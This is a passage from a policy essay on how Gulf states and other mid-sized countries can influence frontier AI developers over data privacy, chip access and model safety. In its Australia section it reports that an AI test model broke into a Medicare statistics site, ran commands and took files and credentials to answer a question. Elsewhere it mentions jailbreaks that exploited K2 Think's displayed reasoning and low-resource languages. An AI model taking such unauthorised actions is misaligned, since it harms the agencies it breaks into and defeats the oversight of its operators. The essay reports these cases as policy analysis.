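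The war with Iran has reduced these advantages. The campus will now probably become a network of sites across the UAE, some underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people. The campus's first phase stands near an air base that hosts American troops, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Air defences and blast-resistant concrete will raise the price of Emirati computing.

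Construction also shifts bargaining power toward OpenAI. Before G42 paid to build, OpenAI wanted a site and the UAE could set terms. Once the site is built, G42 needs a tenant that can fill it. The UAE could in theory cut the power during a dispute, but that would ruin its own investment and scare off other investors.

Saudi Arabia plans to build even more computing capacity, over 14 gigawatts, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). The communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, was promoting the kingdom to AI companies in Silicon Valley, which suggests that it is still looking for tenants. HUMAIN is also seeking outside money, initially $2.5 billion, towards plans for more than 6 gigawatts, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. This need for foreign investment makes it harder for Saudi Arabia to threaten to withhold its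 own capital.

### What the UAE got

The UAE got one of the largest AI data centres outside the United States and access to American chips, and became the first partner in OpenAI's programme for governments. In return, it provided money and a site, and agreed to invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States, where it had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion. Local processing for organisations and the talks on an adapted ChatGPT came later.

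The only item for the general public was a statement in OpenAI's announcement that the UAE would be the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide". News outlets soon incorrectly reported that every resident would get ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month subscription, for free. Khaleej Times (2025) traced the story to that statement, which doesn't mention Plus or a price, and found that the outlets had cited no direct source. When the newspaper asked ChatGPT about the story, the chatbot first repeated the reports and then said that OpenAI had not confirmed them.

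It is unclear what the sentence did promise, since people in the UAE could already use both the free and paid versions. OpenAI doesn't appear to have offered residents free subscriptions since. India had no Stargate site, but in November 2025 OpenAI began giving users there a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan.

The announcement didn't mention whether OpenAI would train on users' chats, how long it would keep them, or what safety tests it would run before offering a new model in the country. The Emirati negotiators may not have raised any of these issues. Their priorities were computing and investment, and a demand about consumer privacy would have drawn attention to a data protection law that the UAE has not enforced.

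### Washington's conditions

The clearest leverage is the US government's over the UAE. Training and running frontier models at scale takes advanced chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, and exporters need a US licence to send the best ones to the Gulf.

G42 had to choose between these chips and its Chinese partners. It sold its stakes in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and two other Chinese technology companies, and scrapped Chinese hardware that a G42 representative valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank whose researchers visited in late 2024. This closely matches the model, because G42 would have had no future as an AI company if it had refused, while the United States could easily do without selling to it.

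The concession may be smaller than it looks. G42's Chinese holdings reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also oversees. The state telecoms company e& kept working with Huawei. Even so, an Emirati strategist told CSIS that "we put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S.", which leaves the UAE poorly placed to threaten an American company.

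The conditions continued under Trump. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China as part of the 2025 campus deal, according to The Straits Times. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. These rules are meant to keep the chips away from China and don't protect the privacy of people whose chats are processed on them.

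Chip licences could also limit how the Gulf states apply their own laws. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American technology companies. He was mainly complaining about Europe, but the Gulf is far more exposed, since a single refused licence could leave a multi-billion-dollar data centre without chips. SDAIA's president would have to consider that risk before signing a large fine against OpenAI.

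### Could they do without American models?

Losing ChatGPT matters less to a state that has a good replacement, and both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have built their own models. The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory, makes the Falcon models. In January 2026 it released an Arabic version that beat larger models from Meta and Alibaba on a public leaderboard of Arabic tests. Abu Dhabi's AI university makes the K2 models. K2 Think, released in September 2025, was a reworked version of Alibaba's Qwen, but its January 2026 successor used a base model the university trained itself.

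These models are respectable but not at the frontier. In December 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the university's K2-V2 a score of 46 on its general index, when the best American models scored in the low seventies. Albergotti wrote in February 2026 that frontier models are out of reach for every country except the United States and China.

The UAE's own choices are better evidence of its models' quality than benchmarks are. G42 helped the university launch K2 Think but is also working with OpenAI on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. Abu Dhabi chose OpenAI's models to check permit applications, though it would have had every reason to use Falcon or K2 if they were good enough.

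Saudi Arabia's main model, ALLaM, powers HUMAIN Chat, which launched in August 2025. HUMAIN says it keeps users' data in Saudi Arabia and complies with the Saudi data protection law. Storing the data there keeps the lupus question away from American companies but not from the Saudi authorities. HUMAIN's statements also don't establish whether it trains on the chats.

Falcon and K2 are open-weight models, so an organisation can keep its chats private by running either on its own machines. But it then takes over responsibility for safety. Soon after K2 Think's release, the security firm Adversa AI used the reasoning the model displays to get around its safeguards.

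Saudi Arabia's strongest alternative to American frontier models is to run the most capable open-weight models, which are Chinese. They are some months behind the best American models but good enough for most of what residents ask a chatbot, and nobody can take back a model that a Gulf government has already downloaded. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was running DeepSeek's model in its Dammam data centre by early 2025.

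The UAE has promised to cut its AI ties with China, and it is unclear whether using a free Chinese model such as Qwen would break that promise. If a ministry moved all its services to Qwen, American officials would certainly worry when G42 next applied for a licence. If the government blocked ChatGPT to improve privacy, many ordinary users would switch to DeepSeek, and their chats would go to China instead.

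MGX may be preparing another alternative. It is developing up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the state bank Bpifrance and Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer. Mistral will get priority access. Its models also trail the leading American ones, but using them wouldn't break a promise about China.

### Oman's position

Oman has the strictest data protection law of the three states and the least to bargain with. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Oman Investment Authority, joined a $6 billion round for xAI in December 2024. But the fund has about $50 billion in total assets, roughly what MGX raised for one technology fund, and those assets have to support the whole Omani economy. Oman has no equivalent of Stargate UAE and no frontier developer as a tenant. Several undersea cables between Europe and Asia land on its coast, but cutting traffic on them would hurt Oman and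 its neighbours far more than any AI company.

Oman is freer than the UAE to block a chatbot because it has no campus, large chip licences or stake in OpenAI to lose. A block would do its government little harm beyond angering roughly a million users, some of whom would switch to another chatbot. The threat is therefore fairly believable, but it puts only about $24 million a year at risk.

Oman would do best to ask for features that companies have already built for others. Building a new deletion system for Omani accounts would take substantial work, whereas OpenAI could easily extend privacy settings it already offers Europeans. With C close to zero, even a small L is enough, so a polite letter from the ministry might achieve as much as a threat.

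## Have mid-sized states changed what frontier developers do?

States with no frontier developer of their own have got foreign AI companies to explain how they use data, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and limit harmful images. They have had much less success with model safety. The UK has achieved more in that area by testing models itself than any state has by giving orders. There is no public report of Oman, the UAE or Saudi Arabia acting against an AI company.

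### Italy's ban and Italy's fine

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to users in Italy.

The Garante offered to lift the order if OpenAI explained how it used personal data for training, gave people a way to object and checked users' ages. ChatGPT returned on 28 April after four weeks. By then OpenAI had added an age check for users in Italy and a form that let anyone in Europe, including people who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training.

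Users outside Europe may have benefited too. On 25 April OpenAI let all users turn off chat history, which also kept those chats out of training. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Reuters that the setting came from months of work and not from the ban. The work probably did begin before the ban, but the ban gave OpenAI a good reason to finish it quickly.

A court overturned the later fine. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training on users' data without an adequate legal basis and for telling them too little about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, along with an order to run a media campaign about AI training, according to Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement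 Case* (2026).

The court held that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, not that the company had obeyed the law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary before the Garante decided the case, and under the GDPR the regulator in a company's main EU country takes the lead. Gulf regulators wouldn't lose on this point, because no Gulf law hands a case to another state's regulator, but they would have trouble collecting a fine.

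### DeepSeek in Rome and Seoul

DeepSeek gave two regulators opposite answers within a few months. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what DeepSeek did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, so the Garante ordered a block. DeepSeek didn't change its practices in response.

South Korea got developers to make several changes. Its Personal Information Protection Commission found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts and device details to companies in China and the United States without proper consent, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses* (2025). One recipient was Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. New downloads of the app stopped in February 2025. Accounts differ on whether the commission halted them or DeepSeek withdrew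 the app voluntarily, though both may describe the same discussions.

DeepSeek told South Korea's data protection commission that it had stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*. The commission also wanted DeepSeek to delete the data it had sent, publish a privacy policy in Korean, appoint a local representative and accept follow-up audits, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. On 28 April the app was available to download again, with a Korean policy and an option to refuse transfers to China and the United States.

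It is less clear how many of the recommendations DeepSeek accepted. Lee (2025), in *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance*, reports a formal notice accepting them, but the Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. Outsiders can't check whether Volcano Engine deleted the prompts it already had, the step that would matter most to someone who had typed in a medical question.

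DeepSeek was removed from the app stores in both countries, so that can't explain why it gave way only in South Korea. One plausible reason is that Seoul listed corrections DeepSeek could make in order to return. Apple and Google have offices in the Gulf, so a Gulf regulator could also use their app stores to put pressure on a developer with no local presence.

### Brazil and Meta

Brazil has more than 200 million people, far too many to count as mid-sized, so its case shows roughly how much a privacy order can achieve. On 2 July 2024 the Brazilian data protection authority, the ANPD, told Meta to suspend a new privacy policy that let it train AI on Facebook and Instagram data. The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. That is about $9,000, which Meta earned in under two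 seconds.

Meta complied anyway, though it said it was disappointed. The Brazilian Report (2024) noted that Facebook alone had 102 million active users in Brazil. Meta also had staff and a subsidiary there, and Brazilian courts do block services. On 30 August, the day the ANPD lifted its order, a Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block X.

During the dispute, Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil, including a popular sticker maker for WhatsApp. The suspension reduced Meta's legal risk and showed Brazilians that they could lose such tools under a strict regulator.

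Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, settled for notices and a right to object. Meta agreed to tell users by email and in its apps that it would train on their data, and to let them refuse, according to a Reuters report carried by KELO. Meta then trained on the data of everyone who did not object. Oman's law requires explicit consent for such training, so if its ministry enforced the law fully, it would be asking for more than Brazil obtained, even though Brazil has about forty times as many people.

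### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 because people were using it to "undress" photographs of real people, and Malaysia blocked it a day later. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, and said the companies had relied on users to report abuse instead of building adequate safeguards (MLex, *Malaysian regulator restricts X's Grok AI after safeguards deemed inadequate*, 2026). The Philippines also blocked it, according to a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies (2026).

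xAI restricted the feature on 14 January, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026). Grok's account on X would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes for users worldwide, but xAI blocked the creation of such images only where they were illegal.

Malaysia restored access to Grok after nearly two weeks and Indonesia after three. Indonesia required a written commitment from X Corp, and the ministry can keep checking compliance, according to Marketech APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026). Malaysia said the platform had added security measures but did not specify them.

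It is hard to say how much of the change these two countries caused. British and Californian authorities were also investigating, and either could cost xAI far more. The blocks probably made the story bigger and gave xAI a deadline, but similar blocks over something that Western regulators tolerate would have been much less effective.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia, which has fewer people than Saudi Arabia, is the only case about how a developer controls its models. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal test model, which lacked the safeguards in its public products, how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in Victoria. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model couldn't find the figures, so it broke into a Medicare statistics site, ran commands and took internal files and login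 credentials. Models also accessed or tried to access three other agencies' systems.

OpenAI discovered the breach of Australia's Medicare portal in mid-August. It emailed the Medicare service on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, and told the last of the four agencies two weeks later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then made the breach public. Within days OpenAI had apologised and promised a taskforce of outside Australian experts to propose better reporting rules. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now reported such incidents immediately and had a system for intervening when agents go wrong, according to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

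At the same hearing, lawmakers asked whether a setting that users must switch off amounts to meaningful consent to training. Jeffrey Bleich, Anthropic's envoy, said the company had explained how training works and how Australia's rules would affect its ability to operate there. His answer implied that the company could leave.

In November the Australian government announced a regulator that would enforce safety standards on every frontier company operating there. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or are slow to report incidents. The government hadn't set the penalties, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026), and any new law would start in 2027 at the earliest.

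So far Australia has promises from OpenAI and a plan of its own. The promise to report immediately could help other countries, but OpenAI can change it. Data protection law might not have helped a Gulf state in the same position. The Saudi duty to report within 72 hours, for example, covers only breaches of personal data, and OpenAI said its models took no records about individual patients.

### What states got, and where it applied

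| Kind of change | Result | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and transfers | DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to one Chinese company; nobody got chats stored locally | South Korea, possibly wider |
| Notices and opt-outs | Successes in Italy, South Korea and Brazil | Europe for OpenAI's form; one country for the others |
| Content | Limits on Grok's images, under pressure from several governments | Partly worldwide |
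| Model safety | A promise of faster incident reports to Australia | Unclear |

States have had the most success with notices and opt-outs, which cost companies little and leave most of the training data in place because few people change a default setting. Developers store chats locally for some organisations, including those in the UAE, but they sell this as a product. None of the four privacy orders required a company to keep consumers' chats in the country.

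No mid-sized state has yet fully succeeded in changing model safety by issuing an order. The changes that companies made worldwide, to Grok and perhaps to ChatGPT's history setting, came when the companies already had other reasons to make them.

### The silence in the Gulf

There is no public record of an order, block, investigation or negotiated change by Oman, the UAE or Saudi Arabia aimed at an AI company. The nearest examples concern other products, such as the Saudi talks that led Roblox to suspend its chat features. OpenAI has reportedly made a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government, which would be a negotiated change if the report is true, but the government was acting as a customer.

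The lack of public reports is good evidence that no Gulf state has blocked a major chatbot, because millions of users would have noticed within hours. A large fine would probably have leaked too. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against private contact. SDAIA doesn't name the organisations it punishes, and outsiders wouldn't see a letter from Oman's ministry, a clause in an Abu Dhabi contract or a filter that a company tightened after a phone call.

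The available evidence also doesn't show that these states would fail if they tried to change what developers do. Oman's law has clearly covered foreign companies only since September, and the UAE has no fines to impose. But private settlements have a drawback even when they work, because other regulators can't ask for the same concessions if they don't know about them. South Korea published its findings about DeepSeek, so other regulators could read them and ask for the same corrections.

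### Who can test a model

To influence safety, a government needs staff who can test a model, access to the model before release, and a right to be told about incidents afterwards. The access and the incident reports are of little use without staff who can judge, for example, whether an unreleased model helps an amateur culture a pathogen, and who can understand the reports.

The UK shows that a state can get access to AI models without a law. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the institute and its American counterpart, according to OpenAI's *Public policy agenda*. In September 2025, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. Those fixes protected users everywhere,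 which none of the orders in the table clearly did.

Developers cooperate because they find the tests useful and want a good report from a government. The British model is limited because cooperation is voluntary, so a company can withdraw when the results are inconvenient. The UK is also unusual because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Washington shares intelligence with Britain that it wouldn't share with Riyadh.

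The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself through an interface or its source code, order changes, impose fines and take a model off the market. But the Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission may not test a model until Europeans are already using it.

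No Gulf regulator has any of these powers over a frontier model. In August, the EU also put ChatGPT under its rules for very large online services, the first chatbot they cover, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ChatGPT Becomes First AI Chatbot to Face Tougher EU Rules* (2026). Those rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, close to the combined population of Oman, the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

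### What the Gulf has

The Gulf's most developed safety document comes from a company, G42, which published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025. G42 had promised to publish one at the Seoul AI summit the year before, as had the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute. At the end of 2025, G42 was the only Gulf company among the twelve developers that METR, an American evaluator, listed as having such policies.

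G42's framework covers biological threats and cyberattacks. It sets a level of ability at which a model would become dangerous, and ties stronger safeguards and security to that level. If G42 can't provide the necessary safeguards, it must restrict the model's release, and if it can't provide the necessary security, it must pause development. A board of G42's own executives oversees this.

One rule makes the framework easy to satisfy for now. If a G42 model scores lower on public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have already judged below the danger level, G42 may presume its own model is below it too. This is sensible for a developer well behind the frontier, and it means G42 may rarely need to run the difficult tests. The framework also covers only G42's models, so it will not apply to the OpenAI models that will run in a G42 building in Abu Dhabi under OpenAI's rules.

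Microsoft, G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university set up a foundation for responsible AI in 2025, but none of the three states appears to have a public institute that tests frontier models. The main international network of such institutes had ten members at the end of 2025, none from the Gulf. Kenya was a member, so Oman wouldn't need to be rich to ask to join.

The UAE is the best placed to start evaluating models, because engineers at its university and its Technology Innovation Institute train large models themselves, which takes similar skills. It could ask OpenAI for early access as part of its next contract. There is no sign that it did so in November.

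A Gulf evaluator could also do work that British and American evaluators neglect. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer 79% of a set of harmful requests by translating them into languages with little training text, such as Zulu. For a group of widely used languages that included Modern Standard Arabic, the figure was about 11%. The researchers didn't test Gulf dialects, or Mehri and Jibbali, which some people speak in southern Oman. Safeguards could be weaker in these dialects and languages.

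The same team could ask each chatbot in Omani dialect which lupus medicines are safe in pregnancy, and have doctors mark the answers. The test would need a few clinicians and a list of questions, but no early access. Oman's health ministry would learn more about the risk to patients from the results than from any current Omani rule.

### Could the Gulf states act together?

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) includes Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar as well as the three states covered here. On the same rough assumptions, consumers in all six states would together bring OpenAI about $430 million a year, still less than 1% of its revenue. OpenAI should accept a demand that cost it $100 million a year if it thought the chance of all six blocking it together was above about 23%.

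A threat to block a developer is hard to make believable. The UAE would have to block a company whose data centre it is building, and it competes with Saudi Arabia for the same investors. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut all ties with Qatar from 2017 to 2021, so a developer wouldn't expect the Gulf states to stay united.

Common rules would be easier, since five of the six GCC states already have data protection statutes and most of these share a European model. The states could agree on one consent screen, one incident form and one office to receive it. The GCC's 2016 agreement on value-added tax is a discouraging precedent, though, because Kuwait and Qatar still hadn't introduced the tax by the end of 2025.

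Joint purchasing has a better precedent, as Gulf health ministries have bought medicines together since the 1970s. They could buy hospital chatbots the same way, with a contract that bans training on patients' questions and requires the developer to report any serious model failure within 72 hours. The ban would protect only hospital patients, but the reporting clause would help more widely because the public often uses the same model.

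A shared service would also need permission under the Omani and Emirati rules on sending hospital data abroad.

### Middle-power coalitions

Other governments have the same problem, and since 2025 many proposals have called for "middle powers", countries with real economic weight that can't match the United States or China, to act together. Late in 2025, researchers linked to the campaign group ControlAI proposed a bloc that would restrict trade with states pursuing uncontrolled superintelligence. A separate group that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that middle powers build advanced models jointly.

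The 2026 proposals are mostly more modest. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise them. McElroy's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026), an opinion piece in an Emirati newspaper, calls for a workaround.

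Governments have so far only issued statements. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November, the UAE and dozens of other countries signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security (The National, *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA said the text was too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

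CeSIA's criticism is fair, though voluntary texts sometimes have practical effects. G42's framework exists because companies made a voluntary promise in Seoul. A promise to build shutdown mechanisms is more useful if someone can check that it is kept, and no Gulf state can do that yet.

The columnist Gideon Rachman makes a more basic objection in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026). He argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Supporters of the project can reply that frontier developers also depend on smaller nations. Developers need chip-making machines from the Netherlands and memory chips from South Korea, and have no good substitute for either. This reply is weaker for the Gulf, which supplies money and electricity that developers can find elsewhere.

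The Gulf states might also not be welcome. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals worth about $10 million, promotes middle powers as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers of agreements, but it refers to "democratic countries". Countries don't need shared politics to sign a statement, since China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. But before sharing an unreleased model, partners would ask who else in Abu Dhabi might see it, given G42's past investments in China and its closeness to the security services.

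Even if a developer gave a Gulf institute early access to its models, the US government could end it. Rose (2026) reports in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* that when G7 leaders met AI executives in June to seek access to frontier models, the US government had just told Anthropic to disable access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
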